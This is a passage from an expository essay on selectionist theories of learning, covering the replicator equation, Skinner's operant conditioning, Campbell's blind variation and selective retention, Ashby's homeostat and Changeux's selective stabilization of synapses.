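The probability of choosing the rewarded key rises by a fraction R_i of the difference between its current value and one. The probability of choosing each other key falls by the same fraction of its current value, so the probabilities still add up to one.

The average effect of one peck on p_i has two parts. With probability p_i the bird pecks key i, and p_i rises by R_i (1 − p_i). With probability p_j it pecks some other key j, and p_i falls by R_j p_i. So

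expected change in p_i = p_i R_i (1 − p_i) − p_i × (sum of p_j R_j over the other keys)

The first term contains −p_i × p_i R_i, which is exactly what the sum over the other keys lacks to be a sum over all of them. Since the sum of p_j R_j over all the keys is the average payoff,

expected change in p_i = p_i (R_i − average R)

Biologists and game theorists call this the *replicator equation* when p_i is the share of type i in a population and R_i is its rate of reproduction. If a type reproduces faster than average, its share grows at a rate proportional to its present share and to the size of its advantage.

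If a bird pecks each of two keys with probability 0.5, and the keys have payoffs of 0.2 and 0.1 per peck, the average payoff is 0.15. The expected change in the probability of pecking the better key is then 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.15) = 0.025. Applying the rule directly gives the same answer. If the bird pecks the better key, the probability of pecking it again rises to 0.6. If it pecks the other key, the probability of pecking the better one falls to 0.45. These outcomes are equally likely, so the expected probability is 0.525, an increase of 0.025.

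The Price equation gives the same result. Suppose a peck on the better key scores 1 and a peck on the other scores 0. The average of payoff times score is 0.1, and the product of the two separate averages is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the covariance is 0.025. All of the expected change is in the selection term. The example also meets Gardner's condition that fitness be a growth factor, because multiplying the better key's share by 1.05 and the other's by 0.95 gives the new expected shares.

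These results describe averages, which a single bird does not follow. Börgers and Sarin showed that a bird's path approaches the smooth curve of the replicator equation as each peck changes the probabilities less and the pecks come correspondingly faster. When each peck changes the probabilities a lot, luck matters. If birds obeyed the rule above with these payoffs, about one in 360 would peck the worse key every time, because each early peck on it makes the next more likely. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a learner of this kind stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1. Chance can likewise carry an inferior gene to fixation in a small population, and selection cannot then bring back the better one.

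Börgers and Sarin fairly described their work as giving evolutionary game theory "a non-biological interpretation". *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, treats population share and probability of action as two readings of the same number. The same equation describes a flock in which 60 percent of the birds always peck left and a single bird that pecks left 60 percent of the time, but only the flock contains types that one could count. Fernando and colleagues similarly point out that nothing replicates when someone uses a computer to solve the chemist Manfred Eigen's equation for replicating molecules.

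### Synapses that track covariance

In 1981 Skinner wrote that the physical basis of natural selection was fairly clear, but that scientists had yet to discover the physical basis of operant conditioning. The neuroscientist Yonatan Loewenstein proposed a candidate in *Synaptic theory of replicator-like melioration* (2010). He considered a large family of rules for how synapses, the connections between nerve cells, change. Under these rules, a synapse changes in proportion to the covariance between reward and the activity of the cells around it, so it grows stronger if those cells tend to be more active than usual when the reward is larger than usual.

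For a choice between two actions, the link to the replicator equation takes only a few lines. Let the animal choose the first action with probability p, and let the activity near some synapse average N_1 with the first action and N_2 with the second. The covariance between reward and activity is then

p (1 − p) (R_1 − R_2) (N_1 − N_2)

The replicator equation for two actions can also be written as p (1 − p) (R_1 − R_2), because R_1 minus the average payoff equals (1 − p) (R_1 − R_2). For the two keys above, this again gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. The remaining factor, the difference in activity, depends on the network. It determines which way each synapse changes and how fast the animal learns, while the payoffs determine which way behaviour shifts. Loewenstein showed that the replicator form holds for any decision-making network that uses such a rule.

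This convergence shows that a brain could do what Skinner described without any special machinery. But it does not mean that the brain contains a population of behaviours. The synapses stay where they are and change in strength, so at that level the change is developmental. Fernando and colleagues therefore class Loewenstein's theory as selectionist in Price's sense but not as Darwinian.

### A population of behaviours that does reproduce

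Jack McDowell, a psychologist at Emory University, took the comparison literally and gave a simulated animal a population of behaviours that breed. He tested it against the *matching law*, the best-established quantitative finding about operant behaviour. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck two keys, each of which paid for the first peck after an unpredictable wait. The birds divided their pecks between the keys in the same proportion as the food they got from them:

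B_1 / (B_1 + B_2) = r_1 / (r_1 + r_2)

Here B is the rate of pecking on a key and r is the rate at which that key delivers food. A key that supplied two-thirds of the food received about two-thirds of the pecks. Later work by William Baum and others led to a looser form, B_1/B_2 = b (r_1/r_2)^a, where b allows for a bias towards one key. The exponent a is typically about 0.8, so a bird that gets four times as much food from one key pecks it only about three times as often.

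McDowell's program holds 100 potential behaviours, each a whole number from 0 to 1,023 written as ten binary digits. At each time step it emits one of them at random, and numbers in a certain range count as pecks on a key. If the behaviour earns a reward, the program is more likely to choose parents for the next generation from behaviours with numbers close to the rewarded one. If not, it chooses parents at random. Each offspring takes some digits from one parent and the rest from another, and then a few digits in the population flip at random.

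In *A computational model of selection by consequences* (2004), McDowell rewarded these simulated animals at various average rates on a single key. Herrnstein had derived from the matching law that the response rate B should follow a hyperbola, B = k r / (r + r_e), where r is the rate of reward for responding and r_e is the rate of reward from doing other things. The curve climbs steeply at first and then levels off towards a maximum k. The simulated animals produced this curve, and it described their behaviour consistently better than other curves of similar shape. In 2008 McDowell and colleagues gave them two keys. The looser form of the matching law fitted well, with exponents around the 0.8 found in live animals, although nobody had written the law into the program. By 2013 he was reporting that the model's steady behaviour conformed to every empirically valid equation of matching theory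 without systematic error.

This gives only limited support to the idea that behaviours evolve inside an animal. The exponent depends on settings McDowell had to choose, such as the mutation rate, and, more importantly, matching does not require breeding. When a key delivers food only after a wait, pecking it more often brings hardly any more food, so the food per peck falls. Under the replicator equation, the probabilities stop changing when the food per peck is equal for both keys, r_1/B_1 = r_2/B_2, which is the matching law rearranged. Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung had shown in 2006 that synaptic rules based on covariance lead to matching in general. An animal that matches may therefore have a breeding population of behaviours in its head, or only synapses that strengthen and weaken. McDowell showed that a strictly Darwinian process would be enough to produce matching, but nobody has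 yet found such a population.

### Whether a response is ever copied

Skinner conceded part of this objection. He wrote in the 1981 article that species and cultures transmit their traits and practices from one generation to the next, but that reinforced behaviour is "transmitted" only in the sense that it remains in the individual's repertoire. By Maynard Smith's standard, something that only remains cannot be a unit of evolution, because it does not multiply.

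Richard Dawkins, who had introduced the term "replicator" in the 1970s, offered a way round this in his 1984 commentary by suggesting that the replicators are the habits in an animal's repertoire. Habits first appear spontaneously, as mutations do, and their consequences determine how often they recur. On this view each peck is a copy of the habit, and a habit that is rewarded leaves more copies. David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn later took a somewhat similar approach, including operant behaviour in a general definition of selection.

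The trouble is that one peck does not produce the next. When a B cell divides, the new gene is copied from the old one, so a mutation in the parent reappears in the daughter. A pigeon's pecks are linked only through its nervous system, which changes slightly after one peck and then produces pecks of that sort more often. If a slightly crooked peck earns food, the next is more likely to be crooked, so there is something like inheritance. But the resemblance comes from a lasting change in the pigeon, which makes Dawkins's habits more like one thing being repeatedly adjusted than a series of things copying one another.

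Skinner's own favourite image also fits poorly with selection. He wrote in 1953 that operant conditioning shapes behaviour as a sculptor shapes a lump of clay. The sculptor does not choose among statues already in the clay. Similarly, "raising the head" is not a separate, ready-made unit, and the trainer shifts a whole range of heights. Even if behaviour is that continuous, the trainer can still select among the particular movements a bird makes over an hour, because they are separate events and some earn food while others don't. These movements form a real but odd population, since they never coexist and most are over before any feedback could affect them.

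### The raccoon's coins and the pigeon's peck

In natural selection, variation arises before feedback and is not guided by it. Skinner assumed something similar about operants. In his 1981 article, he supposed that natural selection had given animals a stock of behaviour only loosely tied to any stimulus, and that consequences then select from it. The most damaging evidence against him concerned this stock of behaviour.

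Keller and Marian Breland had studied with Skinner and went into business training animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) they described animals that learned a trick for food and then got worse at it. A raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it in a metal box. Given two coins, it held on to them for seconds or even minutes, rubbing them together and dipping them into the box and out again. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began after some weeks to drop them on the way, root at them with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and was not earning enough to eat. The animals were treating the coins the way raccoons and pigs treat food. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", and it delayed or prevented the reward that was supposed to control the behavior.

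Pigeons then did something similar in Skinner's own apparatus. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a key for eight seconds and then gave food whatever the bird did. All 36 of their pigeons began to peck the key without any shaping, a result now known as *autoshaping*. The following year David and Harriet Williams made a peck on the lit key cancel the food, and birds still pecked it a good deal. Jenkins and Bruce Moore found in 1973 that pigeons expecting grain peck the key with an open beak, as if seizing a seed, whereas those expecting water touch it with the beak nearly closed, as if drinking. The pecking seems to come from the pairing of light and food, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal, and not from any benefit that earlier pecks produced.

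Werner Honig cited both the Brelands and the Jenkins and Moore study in his 1984 commentary, and Skinner cited them in his reply. Palmer reports that Skinner found the Brelands' conclusions "plausible, and not disturbing" and answered that learned behaviour can also interfere with instinct. In 1953 he had already remarked that pecking usually emerges as a preformed unit, possibly because of the pigeon's genes. His three kinds of selection can accommodate all this if natural selection produced the raccoon's rubbing and reinforcement merely failed to overcome it.

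That reply preserves the general scheme but weakens the case for the second kind of selection. If pigeons can start pecking a key and continue even when pecking loses them food, then the fact that they peck keys for food is weaker evidence that consequences select pecks than it had seemed. In an ordinary experiment, both processes encourage pecking. The head-raising experiment is less open to this doubt because the experimenter picks the height arbitrarily and can change it.

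John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag gave the best account of what had gone wrong, in a 1971 paper on Skinner's experiments with "superstition". In 1948 Skinner had fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and most of them developed some ritual, such as turning in circles. He supposed that food had accidentally reinforced whatever movement it followed. In *Science and Human Behavior* he added that animals are open to such coincidences only because evolution has made them learn from a single reinforcement. Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded the birds' behaviour second by second. The birds did various things after each feeding, but they came to peck as the next one approached. Early on, they had mostly had their heads in the feeder opening when the food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened that behaviour, but pecking displaced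 it.

They concluded that a theory of learning needs two sets of principles, as Darwin's theory does. *Principles of variation* would explain which behaviours an animal produces in a situation before any of them has been reinforced, including those that expecting food is enough to produce. *Principles of reinforcement* would explain which of these behaviours survive. Skinner had worked out the second set in detail but said little about the first. Saying little about variation did no great harm in evolutionary biology, because mutations bear so little relation to what the organism needs, but it did harm the study of animal learning, because expecting food changes what a hungry animal tries.

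So the variation exists before the reward, but it is not blind as variation is in Darwin's theory. Defenders of the analogy have accepted this, and *Further Thoughts on Skinner's Selectionism* treats the apparent exceptions as cases of directed variation. As with mutations in antibody genes, natural selection has narrowed the search before the individual begins it. This makes learning faster, and it means that reinforcement explains less of the result.

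### Waiting for the variant

Operant conditioning selects again from what it has already kept, and in this respect it is more like the germinal centre than like Burnet's original theory. In shaping, each reward shifts the distribution of the bird's behaviour, and the next reward acts on the shifted distribution. This lets a trainer produce a response that had no chance of occurring at the start. Keeping only the best of the original movements would have produced a bird that glanced at the spot.

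But somebody or something has to arrange the steps. Skinner acknowledged the difficulty in his last essay, *Can Psychology Be a Science of Mind?* (1990), in a passage reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation. He wrote that "Selection must wait upon variation" and that the process is therefore usually slow. Evolution had millions of years, he noted, but an animal has to build its repertoire within its own lifetime.

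People often seem to get new behaviour right without gradual trial and error. In Palmer's example, someone driving to Boston reads a map or asks a passer-by and may arrive without a wrong turn, rather than getting a little closer on each trip. Skinner called such behaviour "rule-governed" and distinguished it from behaviour that consequences have shaped directly. Over many attempts, one person finds a route or a recipe that works and puts it into words, and others who have learned to follow instructions can then get it right the first time. Skinner also accepted in his 1981 article that one can introduce new behaviour by showing or telling people what to do, though whether they keep it up still depends on its consequences.

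By the definitions of selection and instruction, the driver's behaviour on that first trip is instructed, because the selection happened in the mapmaker's trial and error. This doesn't explain how a person without a map can solve a new problem at the first visible attempt. Bo Dahlbom's *Skinner, selection, and self-control* (1984) cited an essay on this by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*. Dennett argued that an explanation of intelligence must not assume intelligence at the outset, and that some process of generating and testing candidates is the obvious way to avoid doing so. The candidates need not be movements, because a person can discard most of them in thought before moving.

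## Campbell's blind variation and selective retention

An animal that sees food behind a fence has to move away from the food to get round the fence. A chicken rushes about until it happens on a spot from which it can see the way round, while a chimpanzee looks the situation over and then walks round. Skinner's account fits the chicken better than the chimpanzee. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist best known for his work on research methods, thought that both animals try things and discard the failures, but that the chimpanzee does so in its head. Gary Cziko uses this comparison to explain Campbell's theory in *Evolution Within the Body*.

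Campbell set the theory out in a 1960 article, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He held that every real gain in knowledge, from an animal's new habit to a scientist's new hypothesis, requires a way to produce variations, a consistent standard for selecting among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. Variation and preservation work against each other, which Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, illustrate with a salt crystal growing in solution. If the solution is too hot, atoms leave the crystal as fast as they join it, and at absolute zero they could never move into place.

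The argument for the theory is that a thinker who already knows an idea will work gains no knowledge by having it, while one who doesn't know is guessing. Real gains must therefore come from what Campbell called "explorations going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience" (quoted in Kronfeldner 2009, *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*). The argument is close to the puzzle from Socrates that Jerne applied to antibodies.

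### Ashby's homeostat

Campbell's first papers on the subject grew out of the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who built a machine called the homeostat in 1948, according to the encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Donald Thomas*.

The homeostat has four identical units, each with a magnetic needle on top. The further a needle swings from the centre, the more current its unit sends to the others, and the currents a unit receives push its needle. Whether the needles settle or swing to their limits depends on the strength and direction of these connections. Each unit has a switch with 25 positions, and each position gives the unit's incoming connections different values, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. While a needle is outside its safe range, its unit's switch moves to the next position every few seconds. When all four needles are back in range, the switches stop.

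The four switches in Ashby's homeostat allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two needles together, the machine stepped through combinations until it reached one that was stable under the new conditions. The search is blind because a needle's error determines when its switch moves but not which setting comes next.

The homeostat is weak at retention. It keeps a setting only until something disturbs it, and it cannot save a partial success. Ashby used the example of a thousand wheels to show how much such saving matters. The wheels are spun once a second, and each has an even chance of coming up right. Getting all thousand right on the same spin would take about 10²⁹³ years. If each wheel that comes up right can stay put while the others spin again, getting them all right takes a little over ten seconds.

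### Trials at second hand

People and animals mostly do not blunder about like this, because they can look, remember and ask. Campbell claimed that organisms first acquired these shortcuts by blind variation and selection, and that each shortcut still works by the same process, using trials that take less effort and risk than the ones they replace.

Radar illustrates Campbell's second claim. A ship could find a harbour by bumping along the coast until it met a gap. With radar, a beam searches the coast in the ship's place. The beam sweeps in every direction, whether or not there are rocks, and the echoes pick out the directions that matter. Campbell thought vision worked in a similar way, though an eye sends nothing out. Bickhard and Campbell acknowledge that few people agree with models of this kind.

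By 1974 Campbell had arranged the shortcuts in a hierarchy of ten levels. At the bottom he put problem-solving without memory, as in the homeostat or the paramecium, a single-celled organism that backs away from an obstacle and tries another direction. Higher up are senses that work at a distance, habit, instinct, and thought that relies on sight or memory. At the top are imitation, language and science. The standard used for selection can also be a substitute. For example, a sweet taste stands in for the nourishment that sugar usually provides, so an animal will keep drinking water sweetened with saccharin.

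Dennett defended a similar view in 1975. His essay *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. Both may be parts of one person. In Dennett's version neither part has to be clever, because the generator can produce candidates without information about which are good, and the tester can apply a crude standard. Evolution can supply that standard, because animals whose inner tests were wrong about the world tended to die.

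Dennett later called animals that test actions in their heads Popperian creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our theories die in our stead. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that Dennett sometimes defines the term too broadly, counting any animal that uses information to filter what it tries. Such filtering is selection only if something inside the animal assesses the likely consequences of each option.

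Godfrey-Smith's other objection applies to Campbell as well. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food without trying out any responses. A simple circuit can do this. Suppose neuron A responds to food, neuron B responds to the bell, and both connect to neuron C, which makes the dog salivate. At first only A's connection is strong enough to make C fire. If the bell and food keep arriving together, B is active whenever A makes C fire. Connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger, so eventually B can make C fire by itself. The pairing of bell and food strengthens the connection directly, without any selection from a stock of variants. Godfrey-Smith calls this an instructive process.

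Learning of this kind is also widespread. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, can do it, whereas the survey that Godfrey-Smith relies on lists no worm that learns by trial and error. He therefore thinks evolution probably built an instructive kind of learning before trial-and-error learning. If so, Campbell may be right about how the shortcuts originated, since natural selection produced the worm, but his claim about how they operate is false as a general rule.

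### What "blind" can mean

Suppose a thief wants to open a lock with a four-digit code. He could choose codes by rolling fair ten-sided dice, which would make his trials random and every code equally likely. He could instead count upwards from 0000. This isn't random, but he still has no idea which code will work, and Campbell counted such systematic sweeps as blind. He could also favour codes with sevens because he likes sevens. He is then more likely to try some codes than others, but his taste has nothing to do with which code opens the lock. Finally, he could use what he knows about owners and start with dates that might be the owner's birthday, though no single date is sure to work.

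When biologists call mutation blind, they mean that a mutation's chance of occurring does not depend on whether it would be useful, not that all mutations are equally likely. Kronfeldner calls this "undirected" variation and takes a precise definition from Sober. Let u be the probability that gene A mutates into gene a, and v the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed only if u is greater than v *because* a is fitter than A. A difference for any other reason does not count, so mutation in the germinal centre can be undirected even though some sites mutate far more often than others. The thief who likes sevens is also undirected, whereas the thief who tries birthdays is directed because he chooses them for being more likely to work.

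Campbell's wording varied. In 1960 he wrote that correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones, which suggests that all trials are equally likely. In 1974, after critics complained that his meaning was unclear, he said that by "blind" he meant "unjustified". A trial is unjustified if nobody knows in advance that it will succeed. By this definition, any thief who doesn't already have the code is blind, even one who tries likely codes such as birthdays.

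Kronfeldner describes a scale of how much the factors that will select a variant also influence its production, from not at all to completely. Variation is "undirected" only at the bottom of this scale, but it is "unjustified" everywhere except the very top. Suppose half of all owners use a birthday as their four-digit code. A thief who tries the 366 possible dates will open half of all locks, while one who tries 366 different codes at random will open fewer than 4 percent. Calling both thieves blind leaves out why the first does so much better.

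The weak definition makes Campbell's thesis easy to defend but not very informative. The thesis still rules out foresight and direct imprinting by the environment, but hardly anyone thinks scientists get their hypotheses in either way. In *Universal Selection Theory*, Cziko accepts that some versions of a selectionist account of knowledge may be "inevitable by tautology", but he adds that the account can be stated so that evidence could refute it. A refutable version has to use "blind" in a stronger sense.

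### The dispute over creativity

The stronger sense is hard to defend for creative thought. When the chemist August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that the benzene molecule is a ring, he drew on what he knew about carbon and benzene. Kronfeldner points out that he also used this knowledge to judge the idea. The variation was directed because the same knowledge influenced both the production of the hypothesis and its selection.

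The psychologist Robert Sternberg made a similar criticism in 1998, citing studies in which experts did better than novices on problems that call for some creativity. These studies don't settle whether variation is blind, because experts might do better only by recognizing good ideas when they have them. The results count against blindness if experts also start with better candidates, as Kronfeldner argues.

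The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has been the main defender of Campbell's theory. In 1988 he proposed that the mind shuffles ideas unconsciously and that only a few of the combinations become conscious. If so, thinkers might be guided in which ideas they consider and still combine them blindly. His best evidence was that the proportion of a scientist's work that becomes influential stays about the same throughout a career, even though the scientist's knowledge keeps growing. Kronfeldner replies that figures pooled from so many different situations could look random whatever went on in each scientist's mind.

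Experiments have not settled whether creative thinking is blind or guided. Cziko cites a study in which people produced their best inventions when the experimenters randomly chose both the shapes they had to use and the object's purpose. But random materials can help someone whose own thinking is guided. Kronfeldner cites experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues on the sudden insights people can have after a break from a problem. If unconscious shuffling of ideas produced these insights, a longer break should have made them more likely, and it did not. Insight became much more likely when people had got stuck and then came across a useful clue by chance. This supports the view that a prepared mind makes use of accidents.

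Simonton gradually made concessions. By 1999 he was using "blindness" to mean only a lack of foresight, and in *Creativity as cognitive selection* (2001) he accepted that creativity involves more than one cognitive process. He dropped the Darwinian framework in 2005 but later returned to Campbell's terms with a new measure. The slides *Creativity and Sightedness* (2015) attribute the controversy to a failure to define "creativity" and "blindness", and replace blindness with its opposite, "sightedness", a term they credit to Sternberg.

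Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: its initial probability p of coming to mind, its usefulness u, and how far the thinker knew its usefulness beforehand, v. He then defines

sightedness = p × u × v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

A standard solution with p = 0.9, u = 1 and v = 0.9 has a sightedness of 0.81 and a creativity of 0.01. For an improbable hunch that turns out equally useful, with p = 0.1, u = 1 and v = 0.1, the values are reversed. A useless idea scores zero on both, so an idea can be blind without being creative.

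These definitions make the disagreement clearer, but they also settle it in advance. An idea with a sightedness of 1 must have p = 1 and v = 1, so its creativity is zero. This follows from the definitions rather than from studying creative people, and it does not show whether Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry guided him to the ring.

### One idea at a time

Liane Gabora, another psychologist, has argued since the mid-2000s that creative thought lacks the kind of population natural selection acts on, in which many variants exist at the same time and face the same conditions. A thinker usually considers one idea after another, and each idea can change how she sees the problem, so the next one is judged by a different standard. Gabora also doubts that half-formed ideas are distinct enough to count as variants.

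Kronfeldner still calls this selection, but says it runs in series. The population is then spread out in time, like the movements of Skinner's pigeon. The same is true of the homeostat, which uses only one combination at a time, although Ashby wired in all 390,625 beforehand. In thought, each idea exists before it is tested, but the failure of one idea often influences the next.

Neither the homeostat nor a solitary thinker copies anything, because keeping an idea in memory does not multiply it. When the cycle repeats, a thinker can build on a partial success, as Skinner's trainers did in shaping, whereas the homeostat can only move on to another ready-made setting. By Maynard Smith's standard, neither carries out a Darwinian process, although Campbell never required ideas to multiply.

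### Whether guidance is stored selection

Critics objected that knowledge guides guesses. Campbell replied in 1974 that this knowledge was itself the product of earlier trials and errors. Bickhard and Campbell argue more generally that, without selection, a process can meet a requirement only by luck or because something has guided it beforehand, and that any such guidance must itself come from luck or earlier selection. Since luck cannot explain regular success, they conclude that selection must be at work somewhere.

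Stein and Lipton, in *Where Guesses Come From*, compared a scientist's knowledge to a half-evolved wing. The half-wing limits what can evolve next without making mutation directed, and they thought knowledge could guide guesses in the same way. Kronfeldner answers that a scientist's knowledge is a product of earlier selection among ideas and also helps to produce and judge the next idea. The trees that helped shape the giraffe's neck, by contrast, are not a product of earlier selection among giraffes. Past selection explains how the scientist came to have her knowledge, but her present guesses are still directed.

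The argument from luck and guidance also leaves out a possibility. If someone presses a key into warm wax, the wax takes the key's shape. The fit comes from contact with the key, not from luck, earlier guidance, or a choice among pieces of wax with different dents. Bickhard and Campbell could reply that this is selection, because the moving molecules of the wax settle into whatever arrangement is stable. They say much the same about gravel that passing cars scatter until it comes to rest at the side of the road. But if wax and gravel are both cases of selection, the theory rules out very little.

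Despite these objections, Campbell's claim about origins can still be true of living things. Natural selection may well have produced every mechanism that learns, including the one that lets bacteria store pieces of viral DNA, but that does not mean these mechanisms learn by selection.

### When the error sets the next step

Suppose an engineer rebuilds the homeostat without random settings, so that each needle's deviation determines how much to change the connections, and in which direction, to bring the needle back towards the centre. In Ashby's machine, the error determined only when to try another random setting. In the rebuilt machine it also determines what to try, so the steps are directed in Kronfeldner's sense.

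The steps may still be unjustified, because a correction can overshoot and increase the error. Even so, the process is not selective if the machine always adopts the setting it has just computed, because it never rejects anything. If the engineer added a device that restored the old setting whenever the new one did worse, the machine would select between two settings, one of which it had computed from the error.

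Campbell could point out that the engineer found this design by trial and error. That would help explain why the machine exists, but the needles would still settle because of the corrections.

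## Changeux's selective stabilization of synapses

Neurons hardly ever divide, so experience cannot multiply the useful ones, but it could keep some of the connections between them and let others disappear. In the early 1970s Jean-Pierre Changeux, a biologist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, based a theory of brain development on this possibility.

Changeux recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that he had already replaced instruction with selection once, in the chemistry of proteins. In the 1960s he worked on enzymes that a chemical signal can switch on or off. Changeux, Jacques Monod and Jeffries Wyman proposed that such an enzyme flips spontaneously between a few shapes and that the signal holds it in whichever shape fits. Another explanation was that the signal moulds the enzyme into a new shape.

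Around 1970 Changeux turned to the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that experience early in life affects an animal's visual cortex, and they thought it did so by confirming connections already laid out in the right pattern. Changeux suggested that the early connections are too numerous and variable to be in the right pattern already, and that activity selects among them during sensitive periods.

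### Three states of a synapse

In *A Theory of the Epigenesis of Neuronal Networks by Selective Stabilization*, Changeux, Courrège and Danchin (1973) gave the idea a mathematical form. They were motivated partly by how few genes there are compared with synapses. A human brain contains around 10¹⁵ synapses, but a person has only 20,000 to 25,000 genes, about as many as a mouse, which has less than a thousandth as many neurons. In *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions*, Changeux (2012) attributes the difference between the two brains to a few genetic changes that prolonged the growth of connections after birth and so let experience shape more of the wiring.

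In the theory, genes set a "genetic envelope", which covers the types of neuron, the regions their fibres grow towards and the rules by which synapses change. Within these limits, nerve fibres put out more branches than the adult brain will need, and chance affects exactly where each branch ends up.

In Changeux's model, every synapse is in one of three states. A labile synapse transmits signals but is provisional, a stable synapse transmits signals and lasts, and a degenerate synapse has stopped transmitting. A labile synapse can become stable or degenerate, a stable one can become labile again, and a degenerate one stays degenerate. Which change occurs depends on the activity of the receiving cell over some preceding period, and therefore on the combined signals from all its inputs.

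Suppose five fibres reach a cell through labile synapses. Each synapse can survive or degenerate, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible results, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred synapses. A network that only loses connections can still end up in an enormous number of arrangements, and its past activity determines which. Changeux later summed this up as "to learn is to eliminate".

Changeux and his colleagues also stated, as a "variability theorem", that networks with different stabilized connections can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. One genome can then produce several wirings that behave alike. The young of the fish *Poecilia formosa* are clones of their mother. The branches of particular motor neurons differ between these genetically identical fish, and even between the two sides of one fish, but the fish all swim the same way.

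### Surplus endings on a muscle

The junction between nerve and muscle was the first good place to test the theory, because experimenters can count the nerve endings on a single muscle fibre. In 1970 Redfern found that three to five endings reach each fibre in a newborn rat, but only one remains in the adult.

Pierre Benoit and Changeux tested whether activity controls the loss of surplus endings. In 1975 they cut the tendon of a leg muscle in young rats, which makes the muscle less active, and its fibres kept their surplus endings longer. Three years later they blocked activity in nerves that were growing back into a muscle and again found that more endings survived. Other researchers stimulated the nerve and found that the endings disappeared sooner.

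The results make more sense if active endings compete, because nothing in a resting fibre would then determine which ending is lost. If endings withered from disuse, silencing the nerve should have sped up the loss. Jeff Lichtman and colleagues later found direct evidence of competition in mice. They genetically impaired transmitter release in some motor neurons, and endings from these neurons usually lost to normal rivals on the same fibre. In another experiment, Stephen Turney and Lichtman used a laser to destroy the ending that was winning. The other ending, which had been retreating, grew back and took over the junction, so its retreat was due to its rival and not to a defect.

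This is stronger evidence of selection than the fall from several endings to one, because what happens to one ending depends on the other. A similar fall occurs in the cerebellum, where Francis Crépel and Jean Mariani found that several climbing fibres contact each Purkinje cell in young rats but only one does in adults.

### Counting synapses in the cortex

Nobody can follow a human synapse from birth to adulthood, so anatomists count synapses in the brains of people who died at different ages. Peter Huttenlocher published counts for part of the frontal cortex in 1979. Newborns had about as many synapses per cubic millimetre as adults. The density peaked between the ages of one and two at about 50 percent above the adult average, then fell until about sixteen. His sample had no brains between one and five years old, as Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) point out in *The neural basis of cognitive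 development*, so the timing of the peak was uncertain. In 1997 Huttenlocher and Arun Dabholkar reported that the density peaked at about three months in auditory cortex and after fifteen months in frontal cortex.

Pasko Rakic and colleagues had meanwhile counted synapses in five areas of the cortex of rhesus monkeys. In 1986 they reported that synaptic density peaked between two and four months in all five, then dropped steeply. They concluded that a single internal signal controls when synapses form, and that experience can only affect which ones survive. Selectionists welcomed this. But in 1994 Rakic's group studied more animals and found that the density in the prefrontal cortex stayed high from about two months until puberty. It then declined gradually until age 20, when the oldest animals in the sample had died.

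The human prefrontal cortex follows a similar course. Zdravko Petanjek, Rakic and colleagues (2011) counted dendritic spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit, in 32 people aged from newborn to 91. Children had two to three times as many spines per unit length of dendrite as adults. The surplus began to shrink at puberty and was still shrinking in the twenties.

Primates clearly produce more synapses than they keep, but this is weaker evidence for the claim that learning consists of eliminating them. Children learn to talk, and often to read, before synaptic density in the prefrontal cortex begins to decline. According to Changeux, rats lose few synapses after their peak, yet they learn a good deal. Tissue growth might also account for part of the decline that Huttenlocher saw, since density falls by a fifth if tissue grows by a quarter and the number of synapses stays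 the same. A total count doesn't show which synapses disappeared or how many new ones replaced them.

### What marks a synapse for removal

Recent work has examined how synapses are removed as well as how many. In 2012 Dorothy Schafer, Beth Stevens and colleagues found that microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, swallow nerve endings in a part of the mouse brain that relays signals from the eyes. When one eye was more active than the other, the microglia swallowed more endings from the less active eye. Proteins that help the immune system clear bacteria also appear to help microglia remove these endings.

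In 2021 Masahiro Yasuda, Hisashi Umemori and colleagues silenced some of the fibres linking the two halves of the mouse brain. The silent synapses switched on JAK2, a signalling enzyme inside the neurons, which led to the removal of those synapses. This happened when other synapses nearby were active, as we would expect if synapses compete.

Microglia may matter less than they first seemed to. In 2024 Thomas Brown, Aaron McGee and colleagues depleted them in young mice, and experience still refined the mice's visual circuits normally. Other cells can also remove synapses and may do so when microglia are missing. Alternatively, microglia may mostly clear away connections that neurons have already stopped maintaining.

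Michalowski (2024), in *Finding some stability in adaptable brains*, describes work from Mark Harnett's laboratory on large neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Synapses on some of these neurons' branches stay adaptable in adults, while those on other branches lose their flexibility before the mouse is a month old. Changeux's theory gave every labile synapse the same possible outcomes, but the branch a synapse is on seems to affect how long those outcomes remain possible.

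### Patterns that arise before perception

The theory explained little about how an adult learns a face or a tune after the surplus connections are gone. In his book *Neuronal Man* (1983), Changeux extended it from synapses to patterns of activity. Groups of neurons spontaneously fire together in varied, short-lived patterns, which he called *pre-representations*. When a percept matches one of these patterns, it "resonates" with it, and the brain stores the pattern. In later versions of the theory, reward could also lead the brain to store a pattern.

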